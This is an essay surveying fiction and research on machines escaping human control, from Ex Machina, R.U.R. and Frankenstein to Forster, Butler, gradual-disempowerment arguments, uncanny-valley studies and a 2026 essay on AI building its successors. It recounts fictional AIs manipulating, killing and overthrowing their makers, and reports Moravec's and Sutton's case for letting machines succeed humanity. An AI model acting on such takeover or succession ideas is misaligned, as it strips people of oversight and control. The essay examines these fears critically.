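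Ava, the android in *Ex Machina* (2014), wants to escape. Her maker, Nathan, keeps her locked up and intends to replace her with a better model, as he did her predecessors. He invites a young programmer, Caleb, to test whether she has a mind. Ava persuades Caleb to help her, then stabs Nathan and leaves Caleb trapped in the house. Nathan was secretly testing whether she could escape, so in a sense she too does what her maker set her to do. But she had also told Caleb that she would like to watch people at a busy crossing, and at the end of the film she goes to one. That wish is more clearly her own, and more harmless, than those of the other three machines.

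Popular writers often cite these films as warnings that machines will acquire a will of their own, but only *Ex Machina* really fits that description. HAL and Colossus go wrong while pursuing the goals people gave them, which is much closer to what Norbert Wiener feared.

### Slaves, workers and weapons

Many critics read Čapek's robot rebellion as a disguised slave revolt, and there is plenty in the play to support them. When Helena mentions that her town council "engaged" some robots as street sweepers, Domin corrects her, saying that robots are "bought and sold". Besieged in the third act, he says he wanted to make mankind an aristocracy served by millions of "mechanical slaves". To prevent another revolt, he plans to give each country its own factory and make robots that differ in colour and language, so that they hate one another and never unite. God divided the builders of Babel by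 language in the same way, and slaveholders sometimes mixed captives who spoke different languages to keep them from uniting.

The theme persists in later fiction. An engineer in "Runaround" says that the makers of the early robots gave them "good, healthy slave complexes" to reassure the public. In *Blade Runner* (1982), where artificial people do dangerous work and die after four years, their leader tells the man hunting him that being a slave means living in fear.

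This reading explains why the rebels want to rule, when a servant who merely disliked the work could stop or leave. Masters who hold people by force have good reason to fear that their slaves will one day do the same to them, and writers seem to have carried that fear over to machines. Radius says as much when Alquist asks why the robots killed everyone. "Slaughter and domination are necessary if you would be human beings," he replies, and advises him to read history.

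This reading doesn't fit all of *R.U.R.* or all later fiction. The robots' manifesto in the play addresses robots throughout the world and calls man a parasite, and the robots spare the one man who works with his hands. Čapek was writing three years after the Russian Revolution, and his audience would have recognised a workers' uprising. In *2001*, HAL is a respected member of the crew. Colossus and Skynet were never menial workers, and they are dangerous because people gave them control of missiles.

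Where the reading does fit, it weakens the story as a forecast. Slaves rebelled because they were people who already had lives and wishes of their own. A machine need not have any, and a writer who gives it some assumes what a forecaster would have to show. This doesn't mean that machines are safe, since neither HAL nor Colossus needed a grievance to turn against humans.

### Where uprising fits among the other fears

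Rebellion is only one of people's fears about intelligent machines. In *Hopes and Fears for Intelligent Machines in Fiction and Reality*, Cave and Dihal (2019) surveyed 300 works of fiction and non-fiction and sorted the hopes and fears they found into four pairs.

| Hope | Parallel fear |
|---|---|
| Immortality: much longer lives | Inhumanity: losing one's identity |
| Ease: a life free of work | Obsolescence: becoming redundant |
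| Gratification: AI fulfils one's desires | Alienation: people become redundant to each other |
| Dominance: power over others | Uprising: AI turns against us |

Control connects the two sides of each pair. Someone who stays in control of a machine that does all the work can live a life of ease, but someone who loses control of it may no longer be needed. Uprising is paired with dominance because a machine that can defeat its owner's enemies can also defeat its owner. This fits Colossus and Skynet well, since both begin as weapons.

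The slave revolt fits less neatly into the scheme that pairs each hope with a fear. In Čapek's play, Domin wants robots chiefly so that people will no longer have to work. This is the hope for ease, which the scheme pairs with the fear of obsolescence, and that fear comes true when the maternity wards stand empty. The uprising comes when the same robots become soldiers. Čapek thus combines two of these pairs, which may be why people can read his play either as a satire on industry or as a warning about armed machines.

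A classification like this can show which fears writers keep returning to, but not whether any of them is justified. Cave and Dihal acknowledge that these ideas may be quite detached from the technology itself, but argue that they still matter because they can influence how people develop, deploy and regulate AI.

### The robots that stay friendly

Helpful artificial servants are at least as old as dangerous ones. In the *Iliad*, as Barthelmess and Furbach point out, the lame god Hephaestus has golden handmaids with reason, speech and strength, and they only help him in his workshop. Asimov's "The Bicentennial Man" (1976) begins, like a slave revolt, with a servant who wants his freedom, but resolves the conflict peacefully. The robot Andrew earns money, offers it to his owner for his freedom, and wins that freedom in court. He spends the rest of his long life trying to be recognised as human,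 and finally gives up his immortality for it. Data, the android officer in *Star Trek: The Next Generation*, also wants to be more human and has no wish to rule anybody.

Writers on robots often present Japan as the great exception to the Western fear. Its best-known robot is Astro Boy, the child hero of Osamu Tezuka's comics. In 2007 the Japanese foreign ministry made him its envoy for safe overseas travel, and one city lists him as a registered citizen. Barthelmess and Furbach offer several explanations. In the Bible, God punishes people who try to be like him, while Shinto, Japan's traditional religion, has no such rule and holds that even lifeless objects have a spirit. The robot pioneer Makoto Nishimura expressed a similar idea in 1928 when he described artificial humans as nature's grandchildren. Industrial history may also matter. Early industry made life worse for many European workers,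 some of whom smashed machines, whereas living standards in Japan rose as its economy grew after the Second World War.

These explanations are plausible, but the difference they are meant to explain may be smaller than it looks. Barthelmess and Furbach themselves report experiments by Karl MacDorman that compared university staff in Japan and the United States and found no difference in their attitudes. They suggest that the sample may have been too highly educated to show one. Japanese fiction isn't uniformly friendly either. Astro Boy's inventor builds him to replace a dead son, then sells him to a circus when he fails to grow. In *Metropolis*, a comic Tezuka published in 1949, three years before Astro Boy had his own series, an artificial child leads the robots in a revolt against humans.

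## Why would later generations be the ones to lose control?

Most of the machines in these stories turn on people who were alive when the machines were made. HAL kills his crewmates, Ava kills the man who built her, and the robots of *R.U.R.* take over the world within a few decades. The popular warning usually places the disaster later, among people who are not yet born and will have had no say in it.

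Writers have given three main reasons for expecting later generations to lose control, all of them older than the electronic computer. Machines could build other machines, each a little further from what people first intended. People could come to depend on machines so heavily that their grandchildren no longer know how to live without them. Or one generation could make choices that the next cannot undo.

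### Machines with descendants

In Mary Shelley's *Frankenstein, or the Modern Prometheus*, the creature, lonely and hated, makes Victor Frankenstein promise to build him a female companion, and swears in return to live far from people. In chapter 20, Victor sits in his laboratory on a remote island with the work half finished and begins to have doubts.

Victor worries that the companion could turn out far worse than her mate. She has promised nothing, and as a thinking being she "might refuse to comply with a compact made before her creation". The two might hate each other, which would leave the first creature angrier than before. If they got on, they would want children, and "a race of devils" might then spread over the earth and endanger the whole human species. Victor decides that he has no right to secure his own peace by endangering people who will live long after him. He tears the unfinished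 body to pieces and later sinks the remains at sea.

Victor's point about the promise is good, because a safeguard that works for one artificial being may not work for the next. The rest of his argument is mostly guesswork, since he draws conclusions about all the creature's possible descendants from one creature, who turned violent after people had rejected him. He also never considers making a companion who can't bear children, although he is assembling her himself. His decision protects later generations but does terrible harm to his own, since the creature takes revenge by killing Victor's closest friend and then his bride.

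Shelley's creatures would have bred as animals do, but Samuel Butler, then a sheep farmer in New Zealand, described how machines could have descendants without any biology. In 1863, four years after Darwin published *On the Origin of Species*, he wrote to *The Press*, a Christchurch newspaper, under the name Cellarius. His letter, *Darwin Among the Machines*, treats machinery as a new kingdom of life that descends from the lever. People take the place of natural selection by building more of the machines that serve them well and abandoning the others. Butler suggests looking for useless parts left over from earlier designs, similar to the vestigial organs of some animals. He writes that the watch developed from the bulky clocks of the thirteenth century and may one day make clocks extinct.

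Butler concludes that "we are ourselves creating our own successors". He argues that people keep giving machines more power to regulate themselves, and that this power will do for machines what intellect has done for humans. Eventually, he predicts, we will be to them what horses and dogs are to us. For most of the letter he sounds quite cheerful about this. He expects the machines to feel no envy, greed or guilt, and to treat us kindly because they need us to feed them, repair them and produce their young. But then he demands "war to the death" against every machine. If that is no longer possible, he adds, this proves that our servitude has begun.

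The last step is unfair, because people may keep their machines just for the pleasure of having them, and Butler was probably at least half joking. But his reason for expecting kindness is worth taking seriously, and it holds only while machines need people to reproduce. He notes that machinery already helps to make other machinery, and he thinks people would be delighted to see it go further. So that reason would no longer hold for some later generation of machines, and the people alive then would be the first to find out how machines treat people they don't need.

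The blog post *darwin among the machines*, named after Butler's letter, describes the letter as the earliest text its writer knows of in which people are building their own evolutionary successors. The writer is sceptical of one premise, that humans are currently supreme on earth.

In a later preface to his novel *Erewhon* (1872), Butler recalled that the letter was also the first part of the book he wrote. The people of Erewhon, an imaginary country, have fought a civil war over machines and destroyed every one invented in the previous 271 years. They chose that cutoff after arguing for years about whether washerwomen could keep a certain kind of mangle.

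The treatise that persuaded them, the Book of the Machines, concedes that machines may not be conscious, but replies that a mollusc is barely conscious either and that machines are developing much faster than animals did. To the objection that machines may not be able to reproduce alone, it answers that red clover has a reproductive system even though it needs the bumblebee to reproduce. The treatise warns about how quickly machines are changing, rather than about any existing machine, and argues for stopping them while people still can. An Erewhonian who disagrees argues that machines are only extra limbs, as a spade is a longer forearm, but he fails to save the machines.

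### People who welcome the succession

Hans Moravec, the roboticist whose bush-shaped robots Bess used as a warning, looked forward to machine descendants. In *Mind Children* (1988), he argued that robots would eventually maintain, reproduce and improve themselves without help, and that people should regard them as their offspring. The robots would leave to seek their own fortunes, like grown children, while humanity faded away like an elderly parent. He thought little of value need be lost, since the machines could remember almost everything about us, and some people might join them by transferring their minds to computers. In his talk *AI Succession* (2023), the computer scientist Richard Sutton, a pioneer of training machines by trial and reward, argued that people should prepare for succession and not resist it.

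The comparison with children is partly sound. Every human generation hands the world over to people it can't control, and few parents consider this a catastrophe. But children inherit human needs and feelings and then grow up among other humans. A machine would have neither advantage unless somebody managed to provide it, and people disagree about whether anybody can. Moravec compares humanity to an elderly parent of machines, but humanity will also have human children. People born in 2050 may not want to make way for machines, and they will have had no say in the decision.

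The serene machines in Butler's letter, which have no desires or regrets, raise a further difficulty. If they have no inner life at all, it's hard to see who would enjoy the inheritance.

### Forgetting how the machine works

In E. M. Forster's story *The Machine Stops* (1909), people lose control of a machine, with no rival species involved. They live underground, each alone in a cell, and the worldwide Machine supplies their food, air, music and conversation. Kuno, a young man who has visited the surface without permission, tells his mother Vashti that people created the Machine to do their will but can no longer make it do so.

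In Forster's story, the engineers who understood the whole Machine are dead. They left full instructions, and each of their successors has mastered a portion, but the better a man knows his own duties, the less he understands his neighbour's. When the authorities abolish the respirators that people wear to visit the surface, hardly anyone minds.

Then the music develops a fault. Vashti complains to the Committee of the Mending Apparatus, and when nothing happens she threatens to complain to a higher authority, but learns that all complaints go through the same committee. The bath water begins to stink and the artificial fruit goes mouldy, and people protest for a while and then get used to it. They can't get used to going without sleep, so when the beds stop appearing there is nearly a riot, until the committee admits that the Mending Apparatus itself needs repair. A popular lecturer suggests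 waiting patiently for it to recover. In the final panic, someone asks the inhabitants of Sumatra to familiarise themselves with the central power station in France.

Almost everybody underground dies. A few exiles survive on the surface, where Kuno has met them. Vashti expects that "some fool will start the Machine again", but Kuno is sure that humanity has learnt its lesson.

The passing of generations matters more here than in *Frankenstein*. The people who built the Machine presumably never lost control of it. Their descendants were born into cells and grew up without the knowledge needed to control it, and it would be hard to name the day they lost control. The same lecturer even assures his audience that their descendants will understand the French Revolution better than they do, because those descendants will have one more intermediary between themselves and the facts.

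It isn't clear that Forster's Machine wants anything. Its repair equipment, a mass of long white worms, drags Kuno back underground and kills a woman who comes to help him, but it also carries off brushwood and ferns, so it may just be clearing the area. Forster's world is simpler than ours, with a single system for everything and apparently no curious engineers. In a real society, somebody usually remembers the old method or can work it out from the manuals. Even so, Forster noticed that people's means of repairing a system can decay along with it, which the robot stories mostly missed.

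In Frank Herbert's *Dune* (1965), people escaped this kind of dependence. About ten thousand years before the story begins, humans rose against computers and thinking machines in the Butlerian Jihad, a name that probably refers to Samuel Butler, who wrote *Erewhon*. Herbert says little about the war. An old woman from a powerful sisterhood explains that people once handed their thinking over to machines in the hope of becoming free, but this only allowed other people with machines to enslave them. In later novels by Kevin J. Anderson and Herbert's son Brian, the war is against a ruling machine intelligence instead of human masters, which is much closer to Skynet.

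The victors left a commandment against making a machine in the likeness of a human mind. Their descendants still obey it, and train people called Mentats to do the calculating instead. In Herbert's telling, a later generation can end its dependence on machines, but doing so took about a century of war and left everyone born afterwards with a rule they had not chosen.

### When nobody needs the citizens

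*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025), a recent version of the dependence argument, argues that economies, states and cultures serve people tolerably well partly because they need people in order to function. Consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent of the United States' national output, and for over a century around 60 per cent of that output has gone to pay for labour. A government that depends on its citizens' taxes has a reason to listen to them. If AI did nearly all the work and the government taxed AI profits instead, that reason would weaken, even if no machine had rebelled. Strikes would achieve little, and people without wages would have little money to spend or withhold.

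Butler expected machines to be kind to us as long as they needed us. Kulveit and colleagues apply much the same reasoning to governments and markets.

In this account, competition would drive the change. A firm that insisted on close human oversight would lose business to one that let AI make decisions faster. People would also stop training for jobs they expected AI to take, so some skills would begin to disappear before AI could replace them. The firms that gained most could then use their wealth to influence politics and culture, where people might otherwise have organised resistance.

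In the milder outcome, people stay rich, perhaps on a state income, but have less and less say in what the economy produces. In the worse one, AI systems outbid people for land, energy and raw materials, until people struggle to meet basic needs in a world that looks prosperous. Kulveit and colleagues think the loss of control could be permanent, and say nobody has a concrete and plausible plan for preventing it.

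This argument gives a fairly good reason why later generations would be in a weaker position. People who still work for a living can use the leverage their work gives them to demand shares in the new wealth or constitutional guarantees, but their grandchildren may never have had that leverage.

However, the argument depends on AI improving until it can replace people almost everywhere. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of gradual scenarios that examines Kulveit's account closely, identifies uninterrupted technological progress as an assumption these scenarios share. If AI remained clearly worse than people at some important kinds of work, people would keep some of their bargaining power. States also don't always neglect citizens whose labour they can do without. Norway earns a great deal from oil and gas and is still a democracy, but it was one before it found the oil.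 Many oil states that weren't already democracies have remained undemocratic. If AI wealth worked in the same way, much would depend on the institutions people had set up before it arrived.

### Choices that bind the unborn

In his lectures *The Abolition of Man* (1943; republished by Distributed Proofreaders Canada, 2015), C. S. Lewis considered how one generation's choices bind the next. He was writing about selective breeding, conditioning before birth, and education and propaganda based on a perfect understanding of psychology, not about machines.

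He argues that what people call man's power over nature is really a power that some people have over others. Anyone who can pay may use an aeroplane or a wireless set, but the owners can withhold them, and the same inventions can be used to bomb people or spread propaganda to them. His third example, contraception, extends this power to later generations. People now alive decide whether others will exist, and with selective breeding they could decide what those people will be like.

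Lewis rejects the idea that humanity grows steadily more powerful. He argues that each generation limits its successors and resists its predecessors. If one generation could make its descendants whatever it pleased, everyone born later would be weaker, however wonderful the machines they inherited, because "we have pre-ordained how they are to use them." Even in that generation, a few hundred planners, whom Lewis calls the Conditioners, would hold the real power.

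He also argues that the Conditioners would have nothing to guide them. Teachers used to pass on a morality that they themselves had to obey. The Conditioners decide what kind of conscience their pupils will have, so they can't consult conscience about the decision, and they end up acting on whichever impulse is strongest. This argument seems less convincing. A doctor who learned how to remove a parent's love for a child would not therefore stop loving her own children or thinking it wrong to use the technique.

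The argument about time doesn't depend on this, and it applies to AI with little change. Suppose a few developers fixed the values of AI systems that went on to teach, advise and govern people for a century. Even if the systems followed their instructions perfectly, people born later would have lost control to developers from their great-grandparents' generation.

Lewis himself gives a reason for doubt when he says that educational planners since Plato have achieved very little of what they attempted, and he thanks the "beneficent obstinacy" of real mothers, nurses and children for it. He thought a state with irresistible techniques would overcome this obstinacy, but no state has had them so far. People have always inherited laws, borders and languages they didn't choose, and they usually put up with this because they can change much of what they inherit.

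### When one version builds the next

In June 2026 the AI company Anthropic published *When AI builds itself*, in which Marina Favaro and the company's co-founder Jack Clark describe how the AI model Claude does a growing share of the work on its own successors. By May, Claude was writing more than 80 per cent of the code that Anthropic added to its codebase. A typical engineer was adding eight times as much code per day as in 2024, though Favaro and Clark say this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Taken far enough, the trend leads to recursive self-improvement, but they write that "we are not there yet" and that this outcome is not inevitable.

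People at Anthropic still choose most of the goals, and one of the company's tests suggests that Claude is not yet ready to take over that work. The company collected 129 moments at which a researcher had taken an unhelpful detour, and asked various models to propose a next step. Another Claude, which could see how the session ended, rated the best model's suggestion above the researcher's choice in 64 per cent of cases. But at 127 other moments, when the researcher had chosen well, it rated the models' suggestions higher only about 20 per cent of the time. The data, the models and the judge all belong to Anthropic, so outsiders will find the results hard to check.

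Favaro and Clark think the most likely course is that AI will do most of the development while people set the direction and judge the results. They think progress is less likely to stall, and they also take seriously a future in which AI systems design their own successors. In that future, the models might be reliable enough to solve the remaining safety problems, or wise enough to stop if they couldn't. But the rare faults of today's models could also become more frequent and harder to understand as each version built the next, until people lost control. Victor Frankenstein had a similar worry about his second creature, although Favaro and Clark do not assume that anything malignant is at work.

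Anthropic's use of Claude to check code written by Claude recalls Forster's Mending Apparatus. Claude now writes so much code that human review has become a bottleneck, and an automated Claude reviewer also checks proposed changes for bugs. Anthropic estimates that this reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its claude.ai site. The reviewer is clearly useful, but if it misses the same kinds of bugs as the Claude that wrote the code, people will have to notice them themselves.

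The press made the essay sound more drastic than it is. Axios' *Anthropic warns AI could soon help build its own successors* (2026) highlighted the prospect that each version of Claude might build the next "without human involvement". Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic was urging an industry-wide pause just as it prepared to go public at a valuation of almost $1 trillion. But Favaro and Clark want the world to have the option of a pause, and expect that Anthropic would join one if other leading developers also stopped and everyone could verify it.

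Catholic news outlets took a particular interest because Pope Leo XIV had published an encyclical on AI less than two weeks earlier. National Catholic Register's *Anthropic Urges ‘Pause’ or ‘Slowdown’ of AI Development After Leo’s Encyclical* set the essay beside the pope's warning about "a new Tower of Babel". Christian, in *Catholic expert commends Anthropic for global call to slow down AI*, reported praise from a Catholic specialist on the subject. ZENIT (2026), a Catholic news agency, called the convergence between the Vatican and Silicon Valley striking. But Christian mentions that Anthropic had joined the pope in presenting the encyclical, which makes the convergence less striking. A theologian whom ZENIT cites in support has also worked with the company.

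ZENIT adds that many ethicists worry more that people will gradually hand over teaching, care and moral formation to machines than that machines will suddenly revolt. This is closer to Forster's fear than to the one in Anthropic's essay. A company could keep perfect control over how each model builds the next while its customers lost the ability to bring up their own children.

### Fifty machine generations: an illustration

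A simple calculation can show how much depends on repair. The numbers are invented for illustration, and nobody has measured the real ones.

Suppose a new generation of machines appears every six months, so that 50 pass in the 25 years of one human generation, and each new machine has a 95 per cent chance of keeping its makers' intentions. If people never repair a lapse, about 8 per cent of lines of descent (0.95^50) keep those intentions through all 50 generations.

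Now suppose that people repair four lapses in five as soon as they happen. The risk of a lasting lapse then falls from 5 per cent to 1 per cent in each generation, and about 60 per cent of the lines survive 50 generations intact (0.99^50 ≈ 0.605).

| What people do about lapses | Lines intact after 50 machine generations |
|---|---|
| Never repair them | 8% |
| Repair four in five for the first 25 generations, then stop | 22% |
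| Repair four in five at once, but never find the rest | 60% |
| Repair four in five at once, and four in five of the remainder in every later generation | 99% |

The machines are equally unreliable in every row, so the argument depends on whether correction continues, and above all on whether people can fix what they missed the first time. A 95 per cent success rate sounds quite manageable if failures can be corrected later, but alarming if every failure is permanent.

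In this calculation, half the lines have lapsed after about 14 machine generations, or seven years, if nobody makes repairs. Most of the original makers are still at work then. If people immediately repair four out of five lapses and never find the rest, half the lines have lapsed after 69 machine generations, or about 35 years, when many of those in charge will be the makers' children. So the popular warning about later generations fits best if correction works fairly well at first, or if it slowly decays as in Forster's story. Very rapid self-improvement without correction would threaten the people who started it.

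These figures leave out a great deal. They treat lapses as independent, but models from the same company may share faults, so one lapse could affect many lines. They also count a trivial lapse the same as a disastrous one. A machine that had lapsed might resist repair, or people might copy it more often than the others because it was more profitable, which is roughly how Butler thought machines evolved. But methods of checking may improve, and later machines may help with the checking.

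The figures also leave out dependence. Kulveit and colleagues argue that aligning each AI system with its designers' intentions isn't enough, and people could become powerless in the way they describe even if every line stayed intact. After 50 machine generations, an intact line would still be pursuing what somebody wanted 25 years earlier. Lewis would hardly have called that a success unless the people alive at that point could change the instructions.

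## Does a human shape make the fear stronger?

The reasons for expecting later generations to lose control don't depend on the machine looking like a person. Forster's Machine has no face, and Butler's machines descend from the lever. Popular warnings usually feature a robot with a human body, and experiments suggest that such a body makes people more uneasy. But people can feel uneasy about a humanlike robot without believing that it will escape control.

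The unease has at least three possible explanations. The robot may look eerie, as a waxwork does. It may make people feel that human beings are less special. Or people may assume that a robot with a humanlike body also has a humanlike will. Only this last explanation has much to do with losing control.

### Eeriness

In 1970 the Japanese roboticist Masahiro Mori suggested that people like robots more as the robots become more humanlike, until the robots look almost human and start to repel them. People warm to the robots again only when they can hardly tell them from a person. Mori called this steep dip in liking the uncanny valley.

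Researchers disagree about why humanlike robots seem uncanny. Some think a human-looking body leads viewers to expect human movement, so mechanical movement unpleasantly surprises them. Koschate, Potter and colleagues found that highly humanlike robots bring thoughts of death to mind, and that a robot seems less uncanny if it displays emotions. Monkeys may have a similar reaction. In one study, five monkeys looked less at a realistic computer-made monkey face than at a crude one or a photograph. If this is the same effect, it doesn't depend on having seen films about dangerous robots.

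Martina Mara and Markus Appel tested whether a story could reduce the effect in *Science fiction reduces the eeriness of android robots* (2015). Visitors to an Austrian technology museum met Telenoid, a puppet-sized robot that transmits a human operator's voice, expressions and gestures. Some visitors first read a short story about Telenoid, some read a factual leaflet and some read nothing, according to OnFiction's *Research Bulletin* (2015). The researchers assigned visitors to the three groups at random, and the operator did not know who had read what. EEJournal's *Giving a robot an origin story makes you more likely to trust* quotes the story, which introduces Telenoid as a "communication robot of the new interstellar time" that helps people on Earth maintain their relationships.

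Visitors who had read the story found Telenoid less eerie than the other two groups did. The story made Telenoid seem more human, and this accounted for the drop in eeriness. Only 75 visitors took part in all (72 according to OnFiction), and the story was friendly, so the result doesn't show what effect a story like *Ex Machina* would have.

Yam and colleagues (2021) reduced the eeriness in almost the opposite way. In three studies, one with guests who met real humanoid robots at a hotel in Japan, people found a robot less uncanny if they thought of it as having no feelings. Mori's idea is consistent with both results, since it predicts that a robot will become less eerie if it seems either more human or less human, but that also makes the idea rather hard to refute.

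### Too much like us

*Blurring human-machine distinctions* (Ferrari, Paladino and Jetten, 2016) bases its explanation on research into how human groups treat one another. People like their own group to be distinct, and they resent impostors. In one earlier experiment, gay participants felt that a straight person who claimed to be gay was blurring a boundary that mattered to them. An android that can pass for a person might provoke the same reaction, even though it did not choose to deceive anyone.

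For their first study, Ferrari and colleagues recruited 182 people by email and Facebook and showed each of them photographs of a single robot. It was either plainly mechanical (one was a snake), a humanoid with visible machinery, or an android (one was a copy of the novelist Philip K. Dick). They rated four statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree): that the robot lessens the value of human existence, that it could damage relations between people, that it could easily be used for evil, and that it will soon control humans. The "harm" score below is the average of these four ratings. "Agency" covers planning, self-control, morality and recognising emotions.

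| Robot in the photographs | Looks human | Harm to people | Feelings | Agency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mechanical | 1.22 | 2.19 | 1.35 | 2.50 |
| Humanoid | 2.15 | 2.62 | 1.80 | 2.89 |
| Android | 4.91 | 3.23 | 2.39 | 3.17 |

Androids scored about a point higher for harm than mechanical robots, which is a fairly large difference for social psychology. The difference between humanoids and mechanical robots was small enough that it could have been chance. Even the people who saw an android tended to reject the statements, since their average score was below 4, which means "neither agree nor disagree". Only one of the four statements concerns control, and the average doesn't show how people answered it.

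The second study asked fifty-one psychology students, nearly all of them women, to rate all three kinds of robot and to say whether each kind made the boundary between humans and machines seem blurred. Androids scored highest on this question too, and those scores statistically accounted for the greater harm that students expected from them.

*I, Robot*, a research article that shares its title with Asimov's book, reports three similar studies with 55, 60 and 67 young people, mostly women, recruited through Radboud University in the Netherlands. The link between looking human and seeming to threaten humanity appeared in all three, so it is fairly reliable, at least among young Europeans looking at photographs. It's less certain that the blurred boundary between humans and machines causes the sense of threat, because a student who dislikes androids may agree with any unflattering statement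 about them.

Ferrari and colleagues collected their photographs in 2013, and robots have improved a great deal since then. The Western Journal reports that a humanoid called Figure 02 helped produce more than 30,000 vehicles in an 11-month trial at BMW's South Carolina plant. Figure 02 still looks like a machine with arms and legs, so it belongs with the humanoids in the table. Judging by the responses to the photographs, its appearance should worry people only slightly more than a mechanical robot's would. Workers in the same building have also seen it move and make mistakes, which could make them calmer or more nervous than a photograph would.

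A human shape can also lead people to treat a robot better. Yogeeswaran and colleagues cite evidence that people treat humanlike robots less harshly than machine-like ones and vandalise them less.

### Does the body suggest a will?

Ferrari's participants attributed more agency to androids than to mechanical robots, though only the men showed a clear difference, and the scores were low for every kind of robot. Ferrari and colleagues then tested whether people expected more harm from androids because they attributed feelings or typically human traits to them, and found no sign of it. They concluded that people expected more harm because of the androids' appearance rather than any mind attributed to them. But they report no such test for agency, the quality closest to a will.

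The Radboud researchers did test agency, with mixed results. They compared the three kinds of robot in pairs, and agency helped to explain the blurring of the boundary in one of the three comparisons in their second study and in two in their third. People who credited a robot with more agency also tended to expect more harm from it, but the correlations were modest (0.37 at most) and sometimes negligible. The researchers suggest that participants may have found it hard to imagine that a robot in a picture could think. In any case, planning and self-control fall short of self-determination, so neither set of studies really measured belief that a machine has a will of its own.

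Other researchers have varied the description of the machine. In *Can we control it?*, Złotowski, Yogeeswaran and Bartneck (2017) examined how people react to robots they perceive as autonomous. They conclude in the subtitle that such robots "threaten human identity, uniqueness, safety, and resources". Safety and resources are practical matters, and much closer than identity and uniqueness to what people would lose along with control. The Radboud researchers also describe an experiment by Stein and Ohler in which participants watched an emotional exchange between two digital characters. Participants differed in whether they believed people or a computer controlled the characters, and in whether they thought the characters were following a script or acting autonomously. The characters seemed eeriest to people who took them for autonomous AI.

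Both appearance and autonomy can make a machine more disturbing, but these experiments can't show which has the larger effect, because none of them varied both and measured the results on the same scale. Autonomy probably matters more for the fear of losing control. An android that clearly did whatever its owner said might still be creepy, but people would have little reason to think it would take over.

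### A copy of the image of God

Many believers object to humanlike robots for a reason that resembles the threat to distinctiveness. They believe God made human beings in his image, so a machine made in ours seems to copy something that only God had the right to make. The Western Journal's columnist warns against treating robots as "counterfeit persons" and writes, "God creates persons. We manufacture tools." He expects this distinction to become harder to maintain as robots sound more human.

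How much a robot's shape matters depends on what the image of God is, and theologians have never agreed about that. Few have thought it is the shape of the human body. If it is reason, a chatbot without a body comes closer to copying it than a humanoid robot that carries boxes. If it is the dominion over the earth that God grants in Genesis 1:28, a machine that governed people would be taking their place whatever it looked like. This interpretation fits the fear of losing control best. Others hold that the image is a special relationship with God, which engineers can't build into a machine because God would have to offer it.

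The columnist argues that people are valuable because God made them in his image, not because they are the most intelligent or productive creatures on earth. A believer who accepts this should find humanlike machines less threatening than someone who thinks people are special because they are clever. Anyone who bases human worth on abilities may have to keep giving up examples as machines acquire those abilities. Ferrari and colleagues cite the roboticist Frédéric Kaplan's observation that once machines could play chess, people stopped thinking of chess as typically human.

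Peters (2025), a theologian in Berkeley, looks at the matter from the machine's side in *Machine Intelligence, Artificial General Intelligence, Super-Intelligence, and Human Dignity*. He thinks the deciding factor is selfhood, which includes setting one's own goals. He doubts that current kinds of AI will develop it, quoting the theologian and computer scientist Noreen Herzfeld that a computer has "no will of its own", but he doesn't rule it out for other kinds. He asks whether people would be enslaving a machine if it had goals of its own and they forced it to serve theirs instead.

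In the popular warning, a will of its own makes the machine dangerous. For Peters, it might also give the machine a claim to be treated with dignity. The two views are compatible, and a machine that was both dangerous and entitled to respect would be much harder to deal with than the ones in most films.

### Learning to be a master

Jordan Wales, another theologian and computer scientist, worries about what humanlike machines could do to their owners. *We Must Steward, Not Subjugate Nor Worship AI*, in The New Atlantis, quotes his argument that if androids teach people to treat every humanlike body as a commodity, "we will be trained to be slaveholders." In this scenario the machine obeys perfectly, and the harm comes from owning something that looks like a person and never refuses.

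The New Atlantis adds a comparison drawn from Thomas Jefferson, who wrote that slaveholders' children learned tyranny by watching their parents. It compares only the owners and denies that a robot is comparable to a slave. Jefferson's remark connects Wales's concern to later generations, which Wales's own sentence does not do. Adults who buy an android have already learned to deal with people who say no, but a child who grows up giving orders to an android may learn this later or less well.

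Human shape is essential to this argument, though not to the others, because giving orders to a machine that doesn't look human wouldn't teach anyone to despise people. The argument's weak point is its assumption that habits learned with androids would carry over to people. The children Jefferson described saw real people suffer and saw adults treat it as normal, whereas a child could learn early that an android is a machine. People also seem to treat humanlike robots more gently than other robots, which suggests that they keep some of their manners with them. But that evidence concerns robots that people meet briefly, not ones they own for years.

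The article also gives an example in which the "servant" has no body. Andrea, a fifty-year-old Italian programmer, has a chatbot companion called Lily, which appears on his screen as a young blonde woman. He knows that Lily is a product, and praises her "unwavering" loyalty. If Wales is right, a face on a screen and an obliging manner may be enough to start the training.

### Is Japan different?

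*Public vs Media Opinion on Robots* (Javaheri, Moghadamnejad and colleagues, 2019) summarises some research that supports the familiar contrast between Western and Japanese attitudes. According to one study, people in Western cultures tend to see robots as harmful and as a challenge to what is special about humans, while the Japanese do not. In another, Koreans and Japanese were more open than Spaniards to buying a robot tutor, though they also expected more of it.

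Other evidence doesn't fit this contrast well. Ferrari and colleagues describe a study by Kamide and others in which 900 Japanese respondents watched videos of humanoids and androids in everyday situations. Many feared that people would use the robots for evil, or that the robots would threaten human relations, human identity and humanity in general. Kamide's team built a questionnaire from such comments, and Ferrari's team took all four of its harm statements from that questionnaire, so the statement that a robot "will soon control humans" comes from research in Japan. The hotel guests who found humanoids uncanny were also in Japan, and MacDorman's comparison of Japanese and American university staff found no difference.

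In a 2012 survey for the European Commission, 70 per cent of Europeans were positive about robots, although more than 60 per cent thought it wrong to use them to care for children or for elderly or disabled people. Attitudes can differ even within what outsiders might see as one culture. Javaheri and colleagues mention a study with a humanoid robot in a shopping mall, in which people from the Middle East viewed such robots more favourably than people from North Africa did.

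Attitudes to robots seem to depend largely on what the robot is for. A Spanish parent who doesn't want a robot tutor may be happy with a robot welder, and neither opinion shows whether the parent expects machines to take over. Japan and the West may well differ, but these comparisons are too patchy to show a general difference, and they don't show that the Japanese lack the fear.

### Control without a face

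The strongest objection to worrying about humanlike robots is that a machine doesn't need a body to escape control. The AI agents that attacked Hugging Face had no bodies, so people who judge the danger by appearance will probably fear some harmless robots and overlook some dangerous software.

Telenoid is a good example of a false alarm. Visitors to the museum found the robot eerie, especially if they had not read the story, but it could not act independently because a person was controlling it the whole time.

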